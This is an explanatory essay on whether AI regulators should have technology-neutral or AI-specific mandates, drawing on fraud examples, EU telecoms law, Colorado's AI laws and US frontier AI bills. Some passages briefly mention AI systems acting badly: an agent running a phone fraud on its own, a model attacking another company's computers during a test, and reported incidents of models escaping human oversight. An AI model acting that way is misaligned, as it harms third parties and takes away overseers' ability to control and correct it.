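# Technology-neutral and AI-specific mandates for institutions facing rapid change in AI capabilities

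## What a mandate is and how one ages

A regulator can act only within its mandate, the legal text that gives it authority. This is usually a statute for a national agency and a treaty for an international organisation. A mandate sets out what the institution may act on (its subject matter), which fact brings a particular case within its reach (the trigger), what the institution may then do (its powers), and who can change the text and how (its amendment procedure). The trigger may be that someone uses a technique, causes a harm, or passes a threshold. Some recent AI laws use a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

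A technology-specific mandate defines its subject matter by naming a technology or technique, such as telephones, recombinant DNA or AI. If it names AI, it is AI-specific. A technology-neutral mandate names a function or a harm, such as communication, deception or infection, and applies whatever technology people use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) draws nearly the same distinction, between neutral rules that govern activities and consequences and specific rules that govern particular technical implementations. A layered mandate is a compromise in which the law sets a broad purpose and a lower-level text, which is easier to change, lists the technologies or thresholds.

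Legislators have long used both technology-specific and technology-neutral mandates. US telecommunications law treats different kinds of network separately, and the European Union's AI Act applies specifically to AI. The statute of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, prohibits unfair and deceptive practices whatever technology is involved. Anyone choosing between the two designs today wants to know which one will leave an institution able to deal with the hazard it exists for after the technology changes.

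### Three clauses for one fraud

Suppose criminals clone the voice of a woman's son, telephone her and ask for bail money. A legislature wants an agency, call it the Authority, to act against this. Its drafters offer three clauses:

- Telephone clause: "The Authority may fine anyone who obtains money by using a telephone to pass as another person."
- Deception clause: "The Authority may fine anyone who obtains money by passing as another person."
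- AI clause: "The Authority may fine anyone who uses an AI system to imitate a real person's voice without that person's consent."

Each mandate gives the institution the power to impose a fine and is amended by a new act of the legislature. They differ only in subject matter and trigger.

| What happens | Telephone clause | Deception clause | AI clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloned voice telephones and the mother pays | Applies | Applies | Applies |
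| The cloned voice reaches her through a messaging app | Disputed: is the app a telephone? | Applies | Applies |
| A human mimic telephones | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| An AI system writes her e-mails in the son's style | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
| She sees through the cloned voice and pays nothing | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
| A comedian uses AI to imitate a president on stage | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
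| An AI agent runs the fraud by telephone, though nobody told it to | Disputed: who is "anyone"? | Disputed, for the same reason | Disputed: who "uses" the system? |

Fraudsters can read a statute and choose a technique it doesn't cover. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* calls this regulatory arbitrage, in which people switch to another technical approach to escape a rule and still cause the same harm. The paper uses legal scholar Dan Burk's term "perverse innovations" for products that people design around the letter of a rule. A fraudster can easily move from a telephone to an app, or from a cloned voice to e-mail.

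The deception clause still works after most of these changes, but that alone doesn't make it the better clause, because it lets the Authority act only after somebody has lost money, and only against the fraudster, who may be abroad and impossible to find. The AI clause lets the Authority act earlier, on the cloning itself, which is why it also covers the comedian's act. A redraft could also require companies that sell cloning software to check for consent, a duty that is hard to write without describing the software.

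### Two senses of neutrality

An AI law can be called "neutral" in two senses. It may treat AI the same as other means, applying one rule to a cloned voice, a human mimic and a spliced tape. Or it may cover only AI but treat all AI techniques the same, whether a neural network or a program of hand-written logical rules. The AI clause above and the EU AI Act are neutral only in the second sense. The Act covers only AI, but the European Commission wanted its definition of AI to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". A technology-neutral mandate, as defined above, is neutral in the first sense.

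The term "technology neutrality" was ambiguous before the AI debate. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complained that advocates of the principle used it in several different senses. Maxwell and Bourreau, in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, distinguish three. In the first, a technical standard states the result and leaves companies to choose the means. In the second, a body of regulation applies the same principles to every technology. In the third, regulators refrain from using rules to push a market towards the structure they prefer. The second meaning is the one that concerns the scope of a mandate. Maxwell and Bourreau's example of it is the FTC's statute, which the agency can apply to new technologies and business models without worrying about the limits of its jurisdiction.

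The principle of technology neutrality comes from the early commercial internet. In July 1997 the Clinton White House published a framework for electronic commerce that warned governments against assuming that sixty years of telecommunications rules would fit the internet. By about 2000 International Information Programs, a US government publisher, was circulating a shorter version, which said that rules should "neither require nor assume a particular technology". The European Commission was meanwhile rethinking its telecoms law in a 1999 review, cited in *Technological Neutrality in the EC Regulatory Framework* (Kamecke and Körber 2008).

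That rethinking led to the European Union's Framework Directive (*Directive 2002/21/EC*, 2002), which obliged national regulators to take "the utmost account of the desirability of making regulations technologically neutral". It defined a neutral rule, in a passage Kamecke and Körber quote, as one that "neither imposes nor discriminates in favour of" a particular type of technology, though regulators could still take proportionate steps to promote certain services. This duty to weigh neutrality was much weaker than a ban on naming technologies.

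The Directive replaced separate rules for telephone, cable and mobile networks with a single test, under which regulators were to identify each market, look for a dominant company and impose remedies on it. Maxwell and Bourreau call this revolutionary for its time, but point out that its results were often not neutral. Regulators still treated technologies differently in the decisions they made under the Directive. They usually found that mobile and fixed-line calls belonged to different markets, so mobile operators mostly escaped retail regulation, while the old fixed-line companies did not. Owners of copper networks sometimes had to open them to rivals when owners of other networks did not.

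The Directive had a major revision in 2009 and stayed in force until December 2020, a fairly long time for a telecoms law. But its drafters were mainly worried about competition and about governments favouring one network over another. Its success with those problems is only weak evidence about whether a regulator can keep controlling a hazard as its technical form changes.

### Five signs of ageing

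A mandate ages when its text stays the same while the world changes. Five signs show that this is happening, and identifying each one requires a different kind of evidence.

A gap is a hazard that the institution was meant to deal with but that falls outside its mandate. Under the telephone clause, the e-mails written in the son's style are a gap. The best evidence of a gap is a statement by a court or the agency itself that the agency has no authority over a case. Identifying a gap also requires knowing what the legislature meant the agency to deal with, and statements of purpose are sometimes too vague to settle that.

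Overbreadth is the opposite fault, in which the mandate covers harmless activity such as the comedian's. An exemption that the legislature or regulator later grants is better evidence of overbreadth than complaints from companies, because it amounts to an admission, whereas companies complain about most rules. Neutral wording can cause overbreadth as well as specific wording. Maxwell and Bourreau warn that the flexibility of neutral rules can tempt regulators into new markets before anyone has shown a lasting problem there.

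Contested reach means a dispute, in court or among member states, over whether the mandate covers something new. It is the easiest sign to observe because lawsuits and formal objections leave written records. The dispute does damage even when the institution eventually wins. Maxwell and Bourreau report complaints from European telephone companies that doubt about how access rules would apply to new fibre networks was holding back their investment.

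Unused power, meaning authority that the institution has over a new hazard but does not exercise, can also be a sign of ageing. It is the hardest sign to interpret, since inaction may reflect a shortage of staff, political pressure or a sensible judgement that the problem is small. It counts as ageing only where the authority is clear and somebody has documented the harm. Because the mandate's text is already adequate, redrafting it will not solve the problem, at least not directly.

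Repair time is the number of years from the first official report, ruling or published study that identifies a fault in a mandate to the change of text that fixes it. Legislatures often adopt a text well before it takes effect, so a fair comparison uses either the adoption date or the effective date throughout. If the fault remains, the years elapsed so far are only a minimum.

Repair time looks the most precise of the five, but it needs the most care because it depends on the type of text being repaired. Treaties change when states agree and ratify, statutes when a legislature votes, and guidelines when a regulator decides. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recommends putting broad principles, in reasonably neutral terms, into the statute and specific rules into guidelines, because regulators can amend guidelines faster. If a guideline on AI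 changes in six months and a neutral treaty takes ten years, the gap mostly reflects the amendment procedures rather than the wording. A fair comparison is between texts of the same rank, or between two faults in the same text.

Repair time also misses repairs that leave the text unchanged. A court can read "telephone" to include a messaging app, which fixes the fault without an amendment that the measure would record. Broad wording invites such repairs more than narrow wording does, so a neutral mandate can go decades without amendment either because it never failed or because judges kept repairing it through interpretation. The record of contested reach helps to distinguish the two.

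### Why AI is a hard case

AI makes slow repair of a mandate unusually harmful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is estimated. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR estimates how long each one takes an expert. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's chance of success, which falls as the tasks get longer for humans. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon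 typically works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, and its chance of success varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The AI Act took about 40 months to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as they do at the current rate, they would double about 11.1 times during a legislative process of that length. They would then be roughly 2,200 times longer (2^11.1) at the end than at the start.

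This illustrates the pace of change but is a poor forecast. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, so the same factor would take them to about 60,000 hours, or thirty years of full-time work. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) called speculation about horizons of months or years fraught, partly because its tasks are self-contained, while most human work on that scale requires collaboration.

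The answer also depends heavily on the rate. In its January update of the task suite, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. At that rate, 40 months allow 6.2 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 74. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring about the trend, but changing a doubling time of 3.6 months by 10% in either direction still gives 40-month growth factors from about 1,100 to 5,200.

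Doublings in time horizon are an uneven measure of AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. According to METR, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Judgement also lags: when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

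*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism. It compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI observed internally. If that gap stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark by about five doublings, or eighteen months at the current pace, and legislators would have that much longer. But Naam also finds the gap widening. If that continues, capability at real work is growing more slowly than the benchmark, and the factor of 2,200 is much too high for it.

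Even 74 is a lot for a statute to accommodate. If a legislature fixes a technique or a threshold in the first month of drafting, 40 months later it will apply to systems that the drafters had no chance to examine. A regulator that could amend a guideline in six months would fall fewer than two doublings behind, even at the faster rate.

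## The case for mandates defined by function or harm

Supporters of technology-neutral mandates would leave techniques and thresholds out of statutes because legislatures are slow to update them. A threshold for training compute, for example, can become outdated while it is still law. Many supporters also think AI needs few new statutes, because laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already apply to people who use it.

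### Slow interests, fast techniques

*As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), an essay from the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), states: "Technologies and marketing terms change rapidly. Human interests don't." Its example is killing, which the law forbids whether the killer uses a hammer, a car or a machine that runs AI.

Legislatures didn't have to redefine killing when cars arrived, but they did write many rules about cars, and those rules age. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, supports neutral statutes but lists US rules that never mention AI and still don't fit it. Aviation rules require pilots to hold a medical certificate, and a federal standard requires a car's brakes to have a foot control. General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public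 comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without an answer. ICLE would replace such rules with performance standards, which would require proof that a car can keep its lane and avoid obstacles. A mandate that doesn't mention AI may therefore still not be neutral, because it may require a human operator.

Supporters of these mandates also want to keep specific techniques out of statutes because nobody can forecast them. Calls to "future proof the law" usually lead to a new statute aimed at a specific technological threat. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) instead recommends that courts extend general law case by case, because forecasts are unreliable and early statutes invite biased enforcement and capture by industry. ICLE makes the same point using the economic idea of option value, arguing that a legislature that waits can still write a better rule later. Its model is a 2004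 US law on commercial spaceflight, which held back federal safety rules unless a serious incident occurred and meanwhile required operators to warn passengers of the risks in writing. But space tourists are few, and they consent to the danger. Waiting does more harm when the people at risk have not consented, such as a mother who answers a call from a cloned voice.

### Technology as a target

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Bennett Moses sorted the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds: a new activity may need its own rule, it may be unclear how existing rules apply to it, those rules may cover too much or too little, or a rule may no longer serve a purpose. In a 2013 article, Bennett Moses argued that technology as such is a poor regulatory target, because the reason to regulate is usually a harm that could also arise without the technology,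 and that the lawmaker's real task is to keep the law up to date with what people now do.

ICLE uses the term "targeting error" for a rule that prohibits useful activity and also misses actual harm because its target was poorly chosen. ICLE thinks AI laws are especially prone to this because "AI" covers everything from quality control in factories to language models. Its evidence on cost is weaker than this argument. It cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws could cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years, but that cost comes from having many different laws, and would also arise if fifty states passed differing technology-neutral statutes.

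*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* makes the targeting argument more carefully. A tool that scores job applicants and a tool that scores borrowers do the same sort of work and raise the same worries about fairness and explanation, so one law can sensibly cover both. General-purpose models write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, and share only technical properties such as size and training compute, which are easy to measure but poor proxies for harm. The paper therefore predicts that rules for such models will be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". If that is right, the targeting argument is much stronger against laws about general-purpose models than against laws about hiring software.

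### Designing around the rule

Companies, like fraudsters, switch techniques to escape rules. *Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) describes European seed companies that altered crops with radiation and chemicals because the strict EU rules applied only to recombinant DNA. Chrysler designed its PT Cruiser to count as a light truck rather than a passenger car under US environmental rules. But "light truck" is a kind of vehicle rather than a technique, so companies also redesign products in response to broader categories.

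Supporters of neutral mandates often borrow Burk's examples, but Burk concludes from them that closing loopholes is "likely an ongoing exercise in futility". Regulators might do better, Burk argues, to design loopholes deliberately, so that efforts to avoid the rules produce something useful. Patent law already works a little like this. Competitors who "invent around" a patent may come up with a better product, while the doctrine of equivalents stops them from merely swapping one part for a known substitute. Burk suggests applying that doctrine to other kinds of regulation.

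An equivalence test would treat a messaging app as a telephone under the telephone clause, because everyone knows that one can replace the other. The clause would still name a technology, but the easiest way around it, switching to a known substitute, would no longer work. There would be more disputes about what the clause covers, since somebody would have to decide what counts as a known substitute.

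### Like harms alike

Brian Williamson, a telecoms consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that a rule should apply equally to people and machines that do the same thing. If AI makes mass surveillance cheap, Williamson would consider "a surveillance law", which would also cover databases run by human clerks, rather than an AI law.

Williamson argues on practical grounds that a rule applying only to AI makes AI more expensive to use, so companies keep using people even where AI is more efficient. They also keep using people where AI is safer, and then a law meant to reduce risk increases it. How much this matters depends on whether AI is safer at the task in question. A legislature can't assume that it is, so somebody has to measure it for each use.

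### Agencies that know their sectors

Neutral mandates also leave oversight with agencies that understand the industries concerned. In *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, Diallo (2023) argues that the Securities and Exchange Commission is the right body to supervise recommendation algorithms used by investment firms, while the FTC has more experience with those on social media. Diallo concedes that agencies may struggle to coordinate when one product falls under several of them, and that the approach relies on strong consumer and civil rights law, which is hard to pass in Congress.

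Diallo's best example is credit. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that the decades-old Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to explain a refusal to the applicant even if an algorithm made the decision. ICLE counts the same requirement as a mismatch between old law and new technology. Neural networks don't produce reasons in the form the rule requires, so lenders must either give up models that may predict better or construct explanations afterwards. Both sources favour technology-neutral law and accept that the Act covers decisions made by algorithms, but they disagree about whether the duty to explain still does any good in those cases, which neutral wording can't settle.

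Britain made it national policy to rely on existing regulators. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a government white paper of March 2023, proposed that they apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to contest a decision. It proposed no AI statute or AI regulator. The principles had no statutory force at first, though ministers expected to add a duty to have regard to them later. In July 2024 a new Labour government promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had introduced no bill to impose them, and the 2023 arrangement remained in place. The promise nevertheless suggests a limit to relying on existing regulators, because it concerned general-purpose models, which belong to no single regulator's sector.

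### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, is the favourite cautionary example of people who favour mandates defined by function or harm. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, an important decision about a person's job, loan, housing or similar matters. According to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers of such systems and the businesses using them had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law presumed that a business using such a system had taken reasonable care if, among other things, it completed an impact assessment, reviewed each system every year, told consumers about the system's role and let them appeal against a bad result.

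One of AEI's two objections is to the Act's definition of AI, which covered any machine-based system that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs. In its essay, AEI challenges readers to exclude an ordinary light switch from that definition. The challenge is mostly beside the point, because the Act's main duties applied only to high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a mortgage.

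The more serious objection in AEI's essay, that a state can prevent wrongful discrimination better by "barring discrimination as such", doesn't account for what Colorado's AI law added to an existing ban. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" resulting from the use of AI, so it relied on other law for the prohibition. The Act added a reason for businesses to look for discrimination before anybody complained, and to tell people that software had helped to decide their case. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that an algorithm ranked her is unlikely to sue over it.

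Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) quotes a signing letter in which Governor Polis objected that the Act regulated results "regardless of intent", whereas discrimination law generally focuses on intentional conduct. AEI, by contrast, wants law that punishes bad outcomes whatever the means. Both disliked the Act, but they wanted nearly opposite things from its replacement, so a legislature that agrees to regulate "the harm" must still decide what the harm is.

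The Act never took effect. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler recounts that its starting date slipped from February to June 2026, a federal lawsuit challenged it, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). A task force that Polis convened then agreed terms for a replacement. The replacement passed in under two weeks, with final votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. Counting from the signing letter for the original Act, the repair time was almost exactly two years to adoption and will be about 31 months to 1 January 2027, when the new duties begin.

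Colorado's 2024 Act was replaced before it ever operated, so its replacement doesn't show how well an AI-specific law keeps up with technology. Opponents said that the Act was too burdensome, and hardly anyone said that technology had overtaken it. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (CBS News, 2026).

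The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is better evidence about drafting. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from the technology to its outcomes, which is half right. The new law drops impact assessments and leaves discrimination claims to existing law, adding that the use of an automated tool is no defence. That is close to what AEI wanted. But the law's notice and review duties still apply only to "automated decision-making technology", which it defines as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps someone decide about an individual. This definition does not distinguish among computing techniques, but it leaves out decisions made without a computer, so a biased loan officer working from a paper file owes the applicant none of these notices.

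The new definition is also very wide. To stop it from covering ordinary office software, the drafters excluded 14 named technologies, including calculators, spell-checking and web hosting. They excluded spreadsheets too, but only those that need human analysis and don't use "machine learning, foundation models, or large language models". So although the legislature took "artificial intelligence" out of the definition, it had to name particular AI techniques in the exceptions.

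### Longer life or vaguer words

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats neutrality as a matter of degree. Abstract wording helps a law last, as legislators want, but can make it harder for people to tell what the law requires. Koops studied electronic signatures, the constitutional secrecy of communications, and the misuse of devices in cybercrime and copy protection, and concluded that a law should abstract from particular technologies only to the extent that it still provides enough legal certainty.

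How far that is depends on conditions including the rule's goal, the technology's nature and turbulence, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room the text leaves for interpretation. For AI these conditions conflict. The technology is about as turbulent as any that legislators have faced, which favours abstract wording. But a company deciding this month whether to use a hiring tool needs to know its duties, which favours concrete rules.

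Reed asked in 2007 whether neutrality achieves what legislators want from it. Neutral laws may survive because they specify so little. A statute that forbids "unfair" conduct may stay in force for a century, but that is little evidence that it works if nobody could tell in advance what was unfair. People should be able to tell how a durable mandate applies to new technology. If the mandate is merely vague, disputes over its reach will accumulate. Court records will show only some of them, because companies that can't afford a lawsuit may avoid the new technology.

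Maxwell and Bourreau note that a company can easily follow a rule to install a certain component, but may have to guess which technology will satisfy a rule that specifies only a result. This uncertainty is hardest for small companies. Some technology-neutral rules therefore give examples of technologies that comply and leave companies free to choose others.

Supporters of these mandates generally reply that the statute should be abstract and that guidance and standards should supply the detail. Koops similarly recommends a mix of abstract and concrete rules at several levels, with periodic evaluation. Hildebrandt (2013) and a co-author go further, arguing that technology-neutral law requires technology-specific law to compensate for it. On that view, a neutral statute depends partly on detailed rules, which somebody still has to keep up to date.

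Colorado is now trying this approach with a new law that applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The attorney general may clarify that phrase by rule, and must issue rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin, on what to tell rejected consumers. The interim draft appeared on 6 October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the draft went beyond the statute, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the duties. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, a promise that Crenshaw says businesses can't plan around. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy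 Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules in the same proceeding.

The statute softens the uncertainty by usually requiring the attorney general, until 2030, to give a business 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if correction is possible. This protects a company that misread the law in good faith, but does less for the person the tool turned down. Writing good guidance also requires staff, and the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

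## The case for mandates that name AI

Most people who want AI-specific mandates accept that laws against fraud and discrimination already apply to AI. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, agrees in *The three challenges of AI regulation* (Brookings, 2023). Wheeler would leave old abuses such as scams to existing agencies and create a new agency for digital abuses that nobody has regulated properly, such as the harvesting of personal data, and for whatever is new about AI itself. The disagreement is therefore about hazards that existing law deals with too late or not at all.

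### Hazards that arise before anyone uses the model

A sector regulator usually first encounters a technology as a product, when a bank or a hospital wants to use it. But an AI company can train a model and use it internally, for example to write code, for months before selling it to anyone. During that time, sector regulators have little reason to examine it. In a September letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations asked for independent examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). The groups cited incidents that summer in which models escaped human oversight, and complained that companies had not been fully open about the incidents involving unreleased models.

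*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* takes the opposing view that regulators should target uses and impacts, because a model's risks depend on where people deploy it. This works well for a model that drafts contracts but badly for one that attacks another company's computers during a test, before it has any use to regulate. Computer-crime law covers the attack whatever tool was involved but, like the deception clause, applies only after the damage is done. A legislature that wants to prevent such attacks has to regulate how companies develop and test models, and it would struggle to write those duties without describing AI.

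### A hazard that is nobody's first duty

Wheeler wants AI "at the front and center of an agency's remit" instead of added to existing authority. An agency with a neutral mandate must choose between AI and everything else it covers. In 2023 the FTC and three other US agencies announced that they would apply existing statutes to AI, and Wheeler wrote that this required only "regulatory initiative". That is a lot to require, because an agency that does not take the initiative leaves its power unused, and nobody can accuse it of neglecting its main job.

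Hin-Yan Liu and co-authors, who study how AI disrupts law, argue that policymakers who make rules reactively, one domain at a time, misjudge how severe AI's risks are, treat symptoms instead of structural causes, leave themselves little room to anticipate problems, overlook risks that cut across domains, and fail to keep up with rapid change.

Cloned-voice fraud illustrates most of these points. A telecoms regulator, a banking regulator and a consumer agency might each see a third of the cases and conclude that the problem is small. They could block calls, reverse payments and fine the fraudsters they catch, while the company selling the cloning software continued to sell it as before.

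But these are mainly objections to waiting and to dividing up the work. A general product-safety law that made manufacturers test everything before sale would avoid several of them without mentioning AI. The objection about speed also applies to AI statutes, since the EU AI Act took 40 months. The objection about risks that cut across domains is harder to answer with neutral wording, because somebody has to be responsible for the whole problem, and a legislature can hardly assign that job without saying what the problem is.

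### Wheeler's agency and the risk of capture

Wheeler's agency would identify a problem, set a deadline, and publish a report on the harm and possible remedies. A group from industry, civil society and government would then draft a code of conduct. The agency could approve or edit each item, and the finished code would be enforceable. An advisory group would track the results and start the process again when new problems appeared. Wheeler's precedents include the industry body that writes rules for US brokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision.

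This is a hybrid design. The agency's remit names digital technology, including AI, but its codes would deal with behaviour and effects. The agency could replace a code on its own, but changing its remit would require a new statute from Congress.

Opponents reply that companies can capture a single agency more easily than many. The danger is greater when the agency regulates only a handful of companies, which also employ most of the people it would like to hire. Wheeler shares some of this worry, and warns that licensing can protect the companies that already hold a licence, because newcomers must first persuade the agency, where large companies can use their political influence. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Nine days later, he said that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply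 with the AI Act.

Wheeler's own proposal is open to the same objection, because the companies would help draft the codes. Dividing the work among many agencies doesn't remove the danger either. Banks and drug companies lobby their regulators too, and an AI company overseen by ten agencies with other priorities may avoid scrutiny without lobbying, as long as those agencies remain uninterested.

### Pooling scarce staff

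Few people can test a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models) for dangerous abilities, and regulators must compete with AI companies to hire them. If all fifty states each budgeted for 0.4 of a post, as Colorado did, they would fund twenty posts in total, but no state would have enough staff to test a frontier model.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a plan that would require models to pass a check by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The institute warns that this requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The plan relied on a private assessment industry that didn't yet exist. The institute thinks the government might do the work faster and more independently,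 since there are only about five frontier companies to test.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports private verification, disagrees. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues that fixed rules won't work because AI moves faster than any law. He wants independent verifiers to compete, with accountability for real-world outcomes. Competition could reward speed and skill, but also leniency if AI companies choose and pay their own verifiers.

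A body that pooled scarce staff would lack the sector knowledge that Diallo values in existing agencies. The shortage of staff is a good reason to have a central testing body that other regulators can call on, a role that some governments' AI safety institutes already partly fill. It is a weaker reason to give that body the power to make rules for every use of AI.

### The nuclear comparison

Some technologies carry risks that a general safety duty describes too vaguely. Clarke (2017), in *Foreword*, an introduction to a law journal issue on cyberspace, gives the example of nuclear power and argues that preventing accidents such as Chernobyl and Fukushima required rules written for nuclear plants. A broad duty for any undertaking that is "large" or "intrinsically dangerous" would have been too vague to control a reactor, or else so strict that other power stations, mines and factories could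 not have afforded to comply.

Clarke also gives a smaller example of neutral wording missing a hazard. Australian road rules prohibit "unnecessary noise" from vehicles, whatever kind of engine they have. Electric cars created the opposite danger because they can be too quiet for pedestrians to hear. They now need a minimum noise level. The drafters wrote the rule about a harm instead of a technology, but they chose the harm that older cars caused.

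The nuclear comparison has limits, because the United States and Japan both had dedicated nuclear regulators when the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima happened. The Japanese parliament's inquiry blamed the Fukushima accident partly on a regulator too close to the industry. A specific mandate may therefore be necessary and still fail, partly through the kind of capture that opponents of an AI agency fear.

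AI is also much more varied than nuclear power. Clarke concludes that how suitable neutral rules are depends on how wide a domain they cover, and that lawmakers should choose that scope deliberately and declare it. By that test, the comparison with nuclear power supports special rules for developing frontier models, where a few companies do similar work with similar dangers. It gives little support to a single law for everything called AI.

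### Laws that go out of date in public

Paul Ohm's *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) defends specific laws against the usual complaint that they go out of date. When a law names a technology, the gap left by a newer one is visible, and it is partly useful because it forces a democratic decision. If fraudsters move from telephones to messaging apps, an agency with the telephone clause has to go back to the legislature, and elected members must decide whether it should have power over apps as well. Under the deception clause, the agency or a judge makes that decision, and the public may never hear of it.

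The argument is easier to accept for surveillance than for safety. If a statute lets the police tap telephones and nothing else, they cannot intercept newer forms of communication until legislators vote to allow it. But a safety law that omits a new technology leaves the public exposed to its risks until legislators act.

The argument also depends on legislators responding when a statute's wording fails. Clarke complains that Australia's parliaments are so absorbed in party politics that they spend little time on "un-newsworthy" updates to the law. AI is newsworthy now, but a technical correction to an AI statute may not be. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, would force a vote without waiting for the wording to fail. Legislators can put one in a neutral statute as easily as in a specific one, so Ohm's concern for democratic control doesn't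 by itself require naming a technology.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that the US Congress had by December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

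The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. As introduced in July, it varied developers' duties by company size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A predecessor, the Great American AI Act, set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue, ArcaMax reported. Revenue is a crude sign of danger, since a small company could build a dangerous model, but a revenue threshold doesn't become obsolete when training methods change.

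The July version also had an emergency power, triggered by imminent catastrophic risk rather than a technical threshold. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that a developer under an emergency order could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. No other federal body could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. A law that names AI can therefore take authority away from agencies with neutral mandates.

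The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so the bill's main addition may be a firmer legal basis. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff argued that Congress had already failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves, and called for independent monitors inside AI companies. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both rely on independent organisations to test models.

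The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test a model before internal as well as external deployment, so the Act's trigger comes earlier than MONITOR's. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to observe limits on how fast capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

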